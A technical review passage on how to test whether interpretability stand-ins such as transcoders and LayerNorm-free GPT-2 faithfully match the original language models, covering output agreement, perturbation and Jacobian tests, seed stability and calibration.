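A top-1 agreement figure means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it. Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for the 18-layer model on prompts taken at random from a public collection of text, then filtered to keep only those for which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. They filtered the prompts to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common word, which almost any model would get right.

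*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI assistants store facts about a user, update them and use them to answer questions. It reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest of four Qwen-3 models. The fidelity test used 50 prompts for each of the three tasks and compared one token per prompt. Each prompt ended with the opening of a structured record, which left the model few sensible ways to continue. For the updating task, the next word had to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

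These results don't show that the Qwen transcoders are twice as good as Anthropic's, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ, and nobody seems to have run both on the same test. The prompts alone could make a large difference. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones. If 60% of the tokens in ordinary text are easy, its overall agreement is about 79%, but a researcher would report 50% after testing only hard tokens or 99% after testing only easy ones.

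Keeping only prompts that the original model gets right probably raises the measured agreement, which is the opposite of what removing easy prompts does. When Friedman and colleagues simplified attention in models of computer code, the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often where the originals were wrong. A test limited to correct predictions leaves out those cases, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about most.

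With only 150 prompts, 98.7% agreement means two mismatches, and the 97.3% scored by the two middle-sized Qwen models means four, so the ranking of the models depends on a couple of prompts. Even if the prompts were a random sample of all similar ones, the true agreement for the smallest model could be as low as about 95%.

Mao and colleagues also conclude more from the figure than it supports. In the smallest model, they found no sign of circuits for extracting facts or using them in answers, and they argue that the high agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But a transcoder can give the right next token and still split or miss the features that a circuit search depends on.

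Readers should also check which kind of replacement model a figure describes. Mao and colleagues trace circuits in local replacement models, which include error terms that make them match the original by construction. Only a test without those terms can show how much the transcoders reproduce by themselves.

### Test scores

Task accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right. It is closer than loss to what users care about, but two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. If both score 70%, they may give the same answer on every question or on as few as 40%. Researchers should therefore compare a stand-in with the original question by question, including on the questions the original gets wrong.

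People who convert models to make them faster often report how much of the original's average score the converted model keeps, as Raje and colleagues do. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports the share of tests on which the converted model matches or beats the original, with an optional margin. A score above the original's counts as a success on both measures, but in a stand-in it is a mismatch.

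The scoring method can matter as much as the test. In likelihood scoring, researchers compute the probability the model gives to each listed answer and count the most probable one as its choice. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on QRWKV6-7B, the model converted with RADLADS. The converted model scored within 0.2 percentage points of its original under likelihood scoring but fell 20.8 points behind under generation scoring.

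Kostelec and colleagues then converted Qwen3-0.6B using their GenDistill method, which keeps 7 of the model's 28 attention layers. The table shows three versions that differ only in the last stage of training. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and a lower perplexity is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and the written version uses a corrected set of questions. All figures except perplexity are percentages of correct answers.

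| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag, likelihood | HellaSwag, written | MMLU, likelihood | MMLU, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.7 | 47.3 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| Trained to predict example texts | 21.2 | 47.3 | 24.1 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| Trained to match the original's probabilities | 32.0 | 45.3 | 33.5 | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| The same, counting only the answer tokens | 40.6 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 37.7 | 41.6 |

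The version trained on example texts has the best perplexity and exactly matches the original's likelihood score on HellaSwag, but it is by far the worst at writing answers. Perplexity ranks the three converted versions in the opposite order from both written tests. Someone who chose a stand-in by perplexity or HellaSwag likelihood would pick the version least like the original in use.

Bao points to one reason in a later version of the same study. A model trained on example texts chose "A" for 79.5% of HellaSwag questions when it had to write its answers, compared with 54% for a model trained to match the original's probabilities. Likelihood scoring can hide this problem when it compares the full text of each ending, because the model never has to connect an ending to a letter.

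A lower KL divergence did not reliably lead to better answers either. Kostelec and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary text in an early stage of training from 0 to 500 million tokens, and each increase brought the model's probabilities closer to the original's. But when the model was tested after the final stage, increasing the amount from 100 million to 500 million tokens had barely changed its scores for written answers on MMLU and a test of physical common sense, though its scores on two other tests improved somewhat.

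Average test scores can also hide the loss of a particular ability. The best GenDistill model kept 89% of the original's score on C-Eval, but only 60% on school mathematics problems and 56% on writing code. The mathematics and coding tests require long answers in which each step depends on earlier ones.

### Agreement on whole answers

Small differences between predictions add up over a long answer. Suppose two models choose the same token 98% of the time, and each token is independent of the others. The chance that they write the same 200-token answer is

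0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. On average they write 49 matching tokens before the first difference. To produce identical answers half the time, they would have to agree on 99.65% of tokens.

Disagreements tend to cluster where the original model gives several next tokens similar probabilities, rather than occurring independently, so short factual answers may match more often than this calculation suggests, and stories less often. After the first mismatch, the models are continuing different texts, so agreement measured on shared text no longer predicts their outputs.

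For most purposes, researchers can check whether both models refuse, reach the same number or write code that passes the same tests. Requiring identical text is usually too strict, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help" express the same decision, and two solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same number by different routes. Researchers can also have the original model answer each prompt twice with random sampling to see how often it agrees with itself. If it makes the same decision only 90% of the time, we should not expect a stand-in to agree with it much more often than that.

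### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Many stand-ins are fitted to a sample of data and may match the original only on similar inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested this with small transformers so they could control which inputs were new.

The main task used strings of brackets, such as "([]){}", in which every bracket has to be closed in the right order. The models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening partners, and they seemed to do this in two steps. The first layer's attention head computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second layer's head attended to the most recent unclosed bracket at the current depth.

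Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They projected the queries and keys onto the few directions in which these varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- **Clusters.** They replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones from the same strings.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. This method needs no data.

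They then measured how often each simplified model made the same prediction as the original:

| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Fewer dimensions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different kinds of bracket | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Nested more than ten deep | About 75% | Clearly worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

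On familiar patterns, a stand-in that kept only four of the original model's 32 dimensions matched its outputs nearly 100% of the time. The original needed some of the other 28 to handle new patterns, but a test on familiar patterns alone would have made all 28 seem almost irrelevant.

The mistakes suggest that the simplified models still represented whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but represented the exact depth less precisely. When a simplified model attended to a different position from the original, the two positions were usually an even number of steps apart. A version with eight dimensions failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

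One-hot attention made the opposite error, and someone who studied this stand-in would think that the original handled deep nesting better than it does. On deeply nested strings, the original often gave the most attention to the correct bracket but also gave too much to others, which could lead to a wrong prediction. One-hot attention removed the attention to the other brackets. The stand-in had matched the original on new patterns, so even a test with some unfamiliar inputs could have missed the problem.

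Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. They reduced the queries and keys of one attention head at a time, and counted matches only where the original model predicted the next character correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was not consistently lower on Java code nested more deeply than the models had seen. In code that people write, other clues often show which bracket comes next, so the models may not need to track depth so exactly.

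The gap between Java and the other languages also varied with the kind of character. It was small for spaces and common keywords, which a model can often predict from the nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. An average over all characters and heads would have largely hidden these differences.

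Unfamiliar inputs do not always make the match worse. In a third task, models translated commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The simplified versions matched the original as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar commands, and only slightly less well on longer sequences.

The models were small, and the experiments simplified only one head or layer at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but they doubt that it would always be enough. A feature can be essential for unusual inputs yet account for so little of the variation in the data that the simplification discards it.

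### A test that covers rare and unfamiliar inputs

A good test of output faithfulness has to include the inputs on which a stand-in is most likely to fail. One could set it up as follows:

1. Choose the models. Besides the original and the stand-in, include a vanilla control, as in the LayerNorm experiments, if the stand-in needed any training.
2. Collect ordinary text that nobody used to fit the stand-in.
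3. Collect unfamiliar inputs, such as code, other languages, odd formatting and longer texts. Count the tokens in the fitting data to find out what is missing. OpenWebText, as GPT-2 reads it, lacks tabs and double line breaks, which are among the most common tokens in code and formatted documents.
4. Collect prompts that bring out the rare behaviour of interest. For refusal, pair each request that the original refuses with a similar one that it answers, so that a stand-in that refuses everything gets a poor score.
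5. On each collection, measure the change in loss and the KL divergence in both directions. Report the mean and the median, and read the tokens with the largest differences.
6. Report top-1 agreement separately for tokens on which the original was confident or unsure, and right or wrong.
7. Have both models write full answers, and compare their decisions prompt by prompt.
8. Change details that should not matter, as Bao did by rotating the answer options.

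The results for each collection should stay separate, so that good results on ordinary text cannot hide failures on refusals.

The number of prompts tested limits what agreement between two models can show. If the models agree on all n prompts in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 3/n of similar prompts. Perfect agreement on 50 prompts is compatible with disagreement on 6% of similar prompts, and lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts. If only one ordinary prompt in 10,000 led to a refusal, researchers would need about 30 million prompts to find 3,000 refusals, so they have to deliberately collect or write prompts that are likely to be refused.

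## Testing whether the stand-in works the same way inside

Matching outputs don't show that a stand-in works like the original, so researchers also run perturbation tests. They make the same change inside both models, such as switching off a feature, and compare the effects in later layers.

### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model of their 18-layer research model this way. On an undisturbed prompt its activations match the original's exactly, so any difference after a perturbation comes from how the two models respond. The test has four steps:

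1. Run both models on a prompt and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. Add the same vector to both residual streams at one layer and position.
3. Let both models continue, and subtract the recorded streams from the new ones. The remainder at each later layer is the effect of the perturbation.
4. Compare the two effects.

The vector can be random, or it can be the change caused by altering an earlier feature, which is closer to what happens in normal use.

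Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two effects. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The normalised squared error also takes their lengths into account. If r is the length of the stand-in's effect divided by the length of the original's, then

normalised error = 1 + r² − 2r · (cosine similarity)

A stand-in that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1. One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4. These figures fit an effect as long as the real one (r = 1), since 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, but they also fit an effect only 60% as long.

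The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size became very inaccurate, and larger transcoders did worse. If a predicted effect has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true effect but is twice as long, its normalized squared error is 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no effect.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation distorts the sizes of the changes. In the original model, a large perturbation raises σ, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old σ. They also froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test can't detect differences in how the models redirect attention.

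### Testing an attribution graph

Perturbations can also test the arrows in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. This correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict an effect's exact size or its sign.

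Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Switching off A removes its decoder vector from the residual stream that B reads, so with attention frozen, B's activation is almost certain to fall as predicted. Only the effects on C and on the word really test the graph. The correlation of 0.72 combines these indirect effects with the direct ones.

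One such test in the case studies partly succeeded. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it output 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The features clearly affect the last digit, but the graph doesn't fully explain how.

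In these case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero barely changed the output. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Both choices make it easier to confirm that a feature affects the output, but harder to judge how much it does so in normal use.

A perturbation with no effect is ambiguous too, because other features may do the same job. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed CLT features one at a time in two small language models, and most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. Researchers therefore often perturb groups of related features, but a successful test of a group doesn't confirm the role of each member.

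A graph can also fail because a perturbation changes which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring features at each position. A small perturbation can push an inactive feature over the cutoff, but the graph leaves out inactive features and so predicts no change.

In five public pairs of autoencoders, removing one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the graph's median error was 0.74 times the size of the true change. Li reduced it to 0.12 by recomputing which features would be kept. But on a test of subject-verb agreement, these better predictions about features led to worse predictions about the model's output. Li didn't test transcoders, but they use similar all-or-nothing cutoffs, so they may have the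 same problem.

### A feature that the original doesn't have

Olah built his toy example to show how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism from correct data. The original is a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. Transcoders trained on random lists easily found these two features for every number. Olah then made one particular list, p, account for about 5% of the training data. It had a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognised p and wrote the whole answer:

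contribution to the output = p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here x is the input list, and λ and b are learned constants. The original network processes p like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised something the original had not. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

The sparsity penalty favours the invented feature because it processes p alone, while the original's method needs three active features to produce the same output. This saves the transcoder two active features each time p appears, so the advantage grows with how often p is repeated and how strong the penalty is. In Olah's experiments, the product of repetition and penalty strength determined whether such a feature formed.

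Real training text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorise some of them. A transcoder feature that recognises one such passage may therefore accurately describe the original model. The feature's existence alone can't show whether the original model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

A perturbation can reveal the difference. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. For the list p, the product p · x is 3, so the invented feature has an activation of 1 and correctly writes 1 in the first three places. If we raise the first number to 1.1, the original changes only the first output, to 1.1. The invented feature's activation also rises to 1.1, but it writes that value in all three places.

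### Jacobian matching

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. It summarises the effects of every small perturbation of the layer on one input. For the first three numbers of p, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on the corresponding input. The invented feature's Jacobian, with λ = 1, has 1s everywhere.

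Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The two tables are the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder, and the penalty is the sum of squared differences between their entries. Computing full Jacobians takes too much computation for large layers, but researchers can estimate the penalty by multiplying both tables by random vectors and comparing the results. With the penalty, the invented feature disappeared, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

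A transcoder could exploit a penalty on activation size by learning features with very large weights and very high thresholds. These features are barely active, so the penalty on them is small, but their activations change steeply and can make the Jacobian look right. A penalty that roughly counts active features, such as the tanh penalty, reduces the advantage of learning them.

Superposition makes it unclear how closely the Jacobians should match. If the original spreads a concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the others. A good transcoder should probably leave out the small ones, so a perfect match may be undesirable. Olah presents the method as preliminary and doesn't claim it is ideal.

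In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues later compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of MLP layers in the 18-layer model. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Reconstruction error usually falls with size, so someone who looked only at that error would conclude that the larger transcoders were better.

A transcoder's structure limits how closely its Jacobian can match the original's. Each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to at most 88 independent directions of change in its input. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced the features with small matrices, each of which switches on for certain inputs and transforms many directions together. With the same number of active units, the matrices matched the original's Jacobian better than the features did. It was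 about as easy to tell when a matrix was active as when a feature was, but harder to tell what the matrix did.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT can also leave out a step of the original's computation, because its features can write straight to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, shows this with a two-layer network whose mechanism is known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair:

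e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore the number of pairs that differ, and i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four responded to pairs that didn't differ and cancelled the wrong values. Per-layer transcoders can't write to later layers, and they learned the real second step.

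A perturbation would reveal the problem, but comparing outputs on the 16 inputs never would. If we erase e, f, g and h between the layers, the original always answers "false", while the CLT's answer doesn't change because its first-layer features have already supplied it.

The usual sparsity penalty makes such shortcuts cheap. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature has one decoder of length 1 and gains another of the same length, the joint length becomes

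√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

A second decoder of equal length increases the joint length by only 41%, and ten equal decoders have a joint length only 3.16 times that of one. The tanh in the penalty makes the increase smaller still. If the quantity inside it is 1 for a single decoder, the penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the second decoder raises it to tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89. Using a separate feature in the second layer would raise the total to 1.52. Some CLTs instead fix the number of active features, so extra decoders add no penalty.

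### Skipped steps in language models

In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while contributions in the per-layer graphs were spread over all layers. These patterns fit the theory but are weak evidence of skipped steps, because CLTs are meant to replace repeated amplification with a single early feature, so even an accurate one would probably have more active features in early layers.

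A case study of Gemma 2 2B gives more direct evidence. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, this prediction came partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

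The two graphs imply different behaviour on a licence the model has never seen. The tests on new text favour the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders showed that Copenhagen features activated Denmark features, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The CLT graph didn't show this interaction.

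The most direct remedy would be to penalise the length of each decoder separately, so that a second one adds as much to the penalty as the first. The researchers hadn't tried this. A commenter on an early account of the work tried it in a small experiment with Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers.

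Another commenter objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. The toy network provides one if we let its inputs take other values. With a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives i = 2, although c and d don't differ. A lookup table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs would probably give something else. One of the researchers agreed that such a test would be useful but said faithfulness requires more. Different mechanisms can agree on every possible input, as the two sorting algorithms do.

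The objection is reasonable if researchers only want to predict what the original model will do, but less convincing if they want to know whether a model carries out the steps it describes, or which part of it to edit.

### Features that mirror neurons

Transcoders sometimes invent mechanisms, but Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons in the original model. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder closely match the directions of one neuron's input and output weights, respectively, with cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7.

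One study examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of all features two-thirds of the way through the model but accounted for 64% of feature activity. For Gemma 3 27B, they accounted for 83%. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoder's match to the original layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer was about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. This comparison somewhat favours neuron features, since a copy of a neuron responds as the neuron does. By Olah's argument, a feature that separates concepts in superposition shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. But 0.05 is so low that the other features seem to describe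 little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a stand-in without a transcoder. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. This stand-in performed poorly until they passed each layer's pruned output through one trained matrix. It then had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoder stand-ins did, although it left more of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

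The comparison isn't quite even, because the matrix was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. In a joint replication of circuit tracing by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave a transcoder for GPT-2 similar extra training. Its KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 while the unexplained variance hardly changed, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. But the transcoder's replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the better outputs didn't lead to better graphs.

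Transcoders still pick out some concepts that neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to common word pairs such as "social security". The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text with the right pair in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. It is uncertain whether the original model represents these pairs separately.

Neuron features may also help explain why CLTs skip steps. In two public CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary. They measured only responses to tiny changes and didn't test larger interventions such as switching a feature off.

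### Transcoders trained from different seeds

Training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If a transcoder discovers the original's mechanisms, two transcoders with different seeds should find the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other:

| Features in each transcoder | Features with a match | Matches that are neuron features | Share of activity from matched features |
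|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The number of features grew about thirtyfold, but the number of matches only a little more than doubled. The largest transcoder had only 22,000 features with a match, and the original layer has 20,480 neurons if we count each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In one type of transcoder, many of the features without a match had barely moved from their random starting directions, so the seed largely determined them. In another type, most active features moved far from their starting directions.

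Wider sparse autoencoders are less consistent too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in autoencoders with 512 features, but for only 54.5% in those with 32,768.

Two stand-ins can differ on single features and still agree about what the model represents, just as two people can describe the same positions on a map using differently rotated axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features that rarely reappeared with a new seed lay in low-dimensional spaces that did reappear. Li found that attribution graphs lose much of their content when transferred from one seed to another, and that the lost part lies on features that just missed being active. A finding about a group of related directions may therefore survive a change of seed even if a finding about one feature doesn't. Nobody seems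 to have shown this for transcoders.

### Training for the same mechanism

Some methods test whether parts of the stand-in can work inside the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) added small transcoder-like parts to an ordinary language model so that it imitated a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers then replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with layers from this stand-in. If the two models represented information differently, the original's remaining layers would not process the new layers' outputs correctly. The mixed models always had a lower KL divergence from the original than the full stand-in did, so the layers seem to be compatible.

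This compatibility depended on a training term called the bridging loss. Without it, the stand-in's internal vectors were still close to the original's, but the mixed models diverged much more. Vectors can therefore be close on average and still differ in ways that affect later layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues train pieces that add up to the original model's weights, and they include a stricter test in that training. For each input, training identifies the pieces that matter. The model should then give the same output after researchers remove any combination of the others, wholly or in part. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Both would seem unnecessary if researchers only removed them together, because the logit would stay the same, but removing just one shifts it by 5. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations, which can miss such cases. The new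 version searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change.

Because the pieces are parts of the original model's weights, researchers can also test an explanation by editing those weights. A transcoder feature may have no counterpart in the weights to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. So far they have applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

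## Checking calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right. A stand-in can rank tokens exactly as the original does and still be badly calibrated, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order.

This matters most to researchers who study uncertainty, such as how a model hedges by spreading its probability over several tokens when its best guess may be wrong. An overconfident stand-in will seem to hedge less than the original. If it also lacks the components that regulate the original's confidence, researchers won't find those components by studying it, even after correcting its probabilities. Removing LayerNorm disables one such component.

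### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins according to the probability of the top-ranked token:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented stand-in that has made 1,000 predictions:

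| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.043. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error. ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers should also look at the bins to see this.

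A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no guide to which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 44% of the time and always gives its top token a probability of 44% has an ECE of zero. Small samples, on the other hand, would produce a gap between confidence and measured accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 100 predictions with 50% accuracy, the accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points. The 150 prompts that Mao and colleagues used to measure top-1 agreement would be far too few to measure calibration.

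Another check needs no bins and uses the whole distribution. The entropy of a prediction is

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p · log p)

A model's entropy is the loss it would have on average if its probabilities were correct. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the entropy of the text a model generates with its loss on human text. For a stand-in, it is simpler to measure both on the same human text. If the average loss is higher than the average entropy, the model is overconfident.

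### How confidence neurons work

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how a few neurons in the final MLP layer adjust a model's confidence. These neurons, called entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative sizes of the logits.

Confidence neurons can shrink all the logits together because some directions of the residual stream have almost no influence on any logit when multiplied by the output matrix, which holds the stored vector for each token. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and about a dozen such directions. The neurons' output lies almost entirely in those directions. It makes the residual-stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger σ, which reduces the scale of all the logits.

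Suppose the vector has a length of 3 and the top token's logit is 2 higher than that of its only rival. A confidence neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction the output matrix ignores. The new length is

√(3² + 4²) = 5

LayerNorm now shrinks the original part of the vector to 3/5 of its former size, so the logit gap falls from 2 to 1.2. With two tokens, the top token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so it falls from 0.88 to 0.77, though the same token still ranks first. If the divisor is fixed, the neuron's output still lengthens the vector, but the gap stays at 2 and the probability at 0.88.

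Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by holding neurons at their average activation and measuring how much the loss changed, once with LayerNorm recomputing σ and once with σ held at its recorded value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing σ made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, the change in loss was substantially smaller with σ fixed, and for some of them only a small fraction remained. The researchers also found confidence neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

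Freezing σ for a single prompt therefore hides these neurons too. The attribution graph of a local replacement model can't show that a neuron lowered the model's confidence by raising σ.

One confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially important for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages, which made the model much more confident on the second copy. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads, which detect the repetition, substantially reduced the neuron's activation.

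The same study describes token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. These neurons act directly on the logits, so they could keep working without LayerNorm, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

When Heimersheim released the first LayerNorm-free GPT-2, a reader asked whether the model could still regulate its confidence without LayerNorm's division, which confidence neurons depend on. Baroni and colleagues later found that removing LayerNorm made the model overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens instead of about 17.

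The ECE rose to 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.035. The paper gives the original's ECE as 0.0019, which is apparently a misprint, because the reported interval is 0.018 to 0.020. The intended figure is probably 0.019, which would mean that the error rose by about 80%. If 0.0019 were right, it would have risen eighteenfold. The public record lists only the July 2025 version of the preprint, with no correction, and the abstract of the later conference version doesn't give the figure.

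Baroni and colleagues then looked for confidence neurons in the original, the LayerNorm-free model and the vanilla control. They searched for large output weights with a nearly uniform effect on the logits, and found the same top three neurons in all three models. They held these neurons at their average activations on 1,000 sequences:

- In the original, entropy fell by just over 3%, while the loss changed by only about 0.1%.
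- In the vanilla control, the effects were in the same direction but smaller.
- In the LayerNorm-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

The mechanism weakened in the control, so fine-tuning alone can damage it. This may be partly because fine-tuning slightly reduced the set of directions that the output matrix ignores, but Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation.

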